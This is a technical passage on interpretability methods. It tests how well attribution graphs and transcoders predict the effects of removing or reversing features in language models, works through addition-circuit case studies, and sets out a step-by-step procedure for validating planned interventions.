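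Part of the agreement in such a test is automatic, because if feature A writes in a direction that feature B reads, the fixed weights determine how much removing A lowers B's input. The test is informative about whether B then affects feature C and the output as the graph predicts.

On 20 prompts, every feature in the graph was removed in turn and the relative change in later features was measured. The rank correlation between a source's influence in the graph and the effect of removing it was 0.72. Influence on the output also predicted the effect of removal better than a feature's activation or its direct edge to the output did. These results support using the graph to decide what to test first. But a rank correlation gives little information about the size of an effect, and the graph's influence scores have no sign.

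A stricter test applied the same perturbation to the local replacement model and the original, and compared the resulting changes in their activations. One layer later, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, the error would be at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 even if the replacement model's change were scaled optimally, so most of the error comes from the direction of the change rather than its size.

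Over the following layers, directions diverged gradually, but sizes could become very inaccurate, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this happens because the normalisation divisors are frozen, whereas in the original model they rescale the stream as it changes. Single-layer transcoders had similar directional accuracy and a lower squared error after one layer, but in the largest versions the errors then grew slightly faster than with CLTs.

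Their case studies look more successful than these averages, partly because the tests were coarser. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed groups of related features together, checked whether the effects had the expected direction, and reported the layer range with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation, because setting them to zero changed the output too little. In one acronym task, multiplying a single-feature group by −1 had only a minor effect, while multiplying it by −5 had a clear one.

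In one addition problem, the graph correctly identified features that control the answer's last digit, but didn't reliably predict which digit would replace it when those features were reversed. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 36 + 59 with 95. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer became 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should give an answer ending in 2, but the model answered 91.

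### Removing features that perform addition

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined addition in more detail, starting from a circuit that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B. The circuit consists of 28 neurons in one MLP block that write to a 16-dimensional part of the residual stream. In a public transcoder for the same block, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the 87 features whose decoder vectors lie mostly or partly in those dimensions. Of these, 63 closely match one of the neurons and 24 match less well.

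One experiment kept the original MLP block and subtracted each feature's contribution, as estimated by the transcoder, from the block's output. This tests the transcoder's description inside the original model, so approximation error elsewhere in the transcoder can't cause the result.

| What they removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
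| The 63 features that match neurons | 75.2% |
| The same 63, subtracted twice | 43.7% |
| The 24 other features | no noticeable change |

Removing all 87 features does nearly as much damage as removing the neurons, so together they account for most of what the neurons contribute to addition. The 63 neuron-like features have a clear effect of their own, but they explain only part of the fall to 30.6%.

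Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the other 24 as artifacts of incomplete training, with good reason: only 10 of them are active on addition prompts, and removing the 24 alone changes nothing. Yet removing them along with the 63 lowers accuracy by a further 45 points. Perhaps the model can lose a small contribution when the rest is intact, but not when most of it is gone. Testing features one group at a time, or adding up their separate effects, can therefore miss a real contribution.

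### Checking a planned intervention

A test at a single strength can favor the wrong description. Take f at (1, 2) again, with the surrogate g = 2 ReLU(x₁), and change only x₂:

| New value of x₂ | True change in f | Exact Jacobian | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| −2 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

The smaller changes to x₂ show that it affects f and that the surrogate is wrong. Reversing the sign of x₂, as researchers often do with features, has no effect on f, so someone who ran only this test would conclude that x₂ doesn't matter and that the surrogate is right.

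The following procedure guards against this and the other errors described above:

1. Predict the result before running the model. Write down the expected sign and size of the change in the output, the intermediate features that should change, and something that should stay the same. If the prediction comes from a surrogate, also compute the exact Jacobian's prediction Jδ for comparison.

2. Apply the change in the original model at several strengths, for example 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 times the planned size, and plot the effect. The smallest change should agree with Jδ, and the point where the curve departs from a straight line shows how far the derivative is reliable. Run each strength with the attention weights frozen and again with them free. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, replacing a whole activation vector kept 90% of its effect when attention was frozen, but edits along learned directions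 had side effects that ran largely through attention. An attention weight of 0.001 becomes large once its score rises by about log(1000), or 6.9, and training can find a direction that does this.

3. Repeat the test with random directions of the same length, at the same layer and token positions. Use at least 20 of them, so that the planned edit can be compared with a range of results. This is a lenient control, since Ameisen and colleagues note that random directions may fall where the model is relatively insensitive. A harder one uses the decoder vectors of unrelated active features, or the difference between the activations on two unrelated prompts, rescaled to the same length.

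4. Fix the layer, strength and set of features, then test on inputs that played no part in choosing them. For a relation map, these should include new subjects and new wordings of the question. For a feature, they should include prompts where its label predicts an effect and prompts where it predicts none, as in the software-licence study. Measure the model's accuracy on unrelated tasks as well, because an edit that damages the model in general can also change the target answer.
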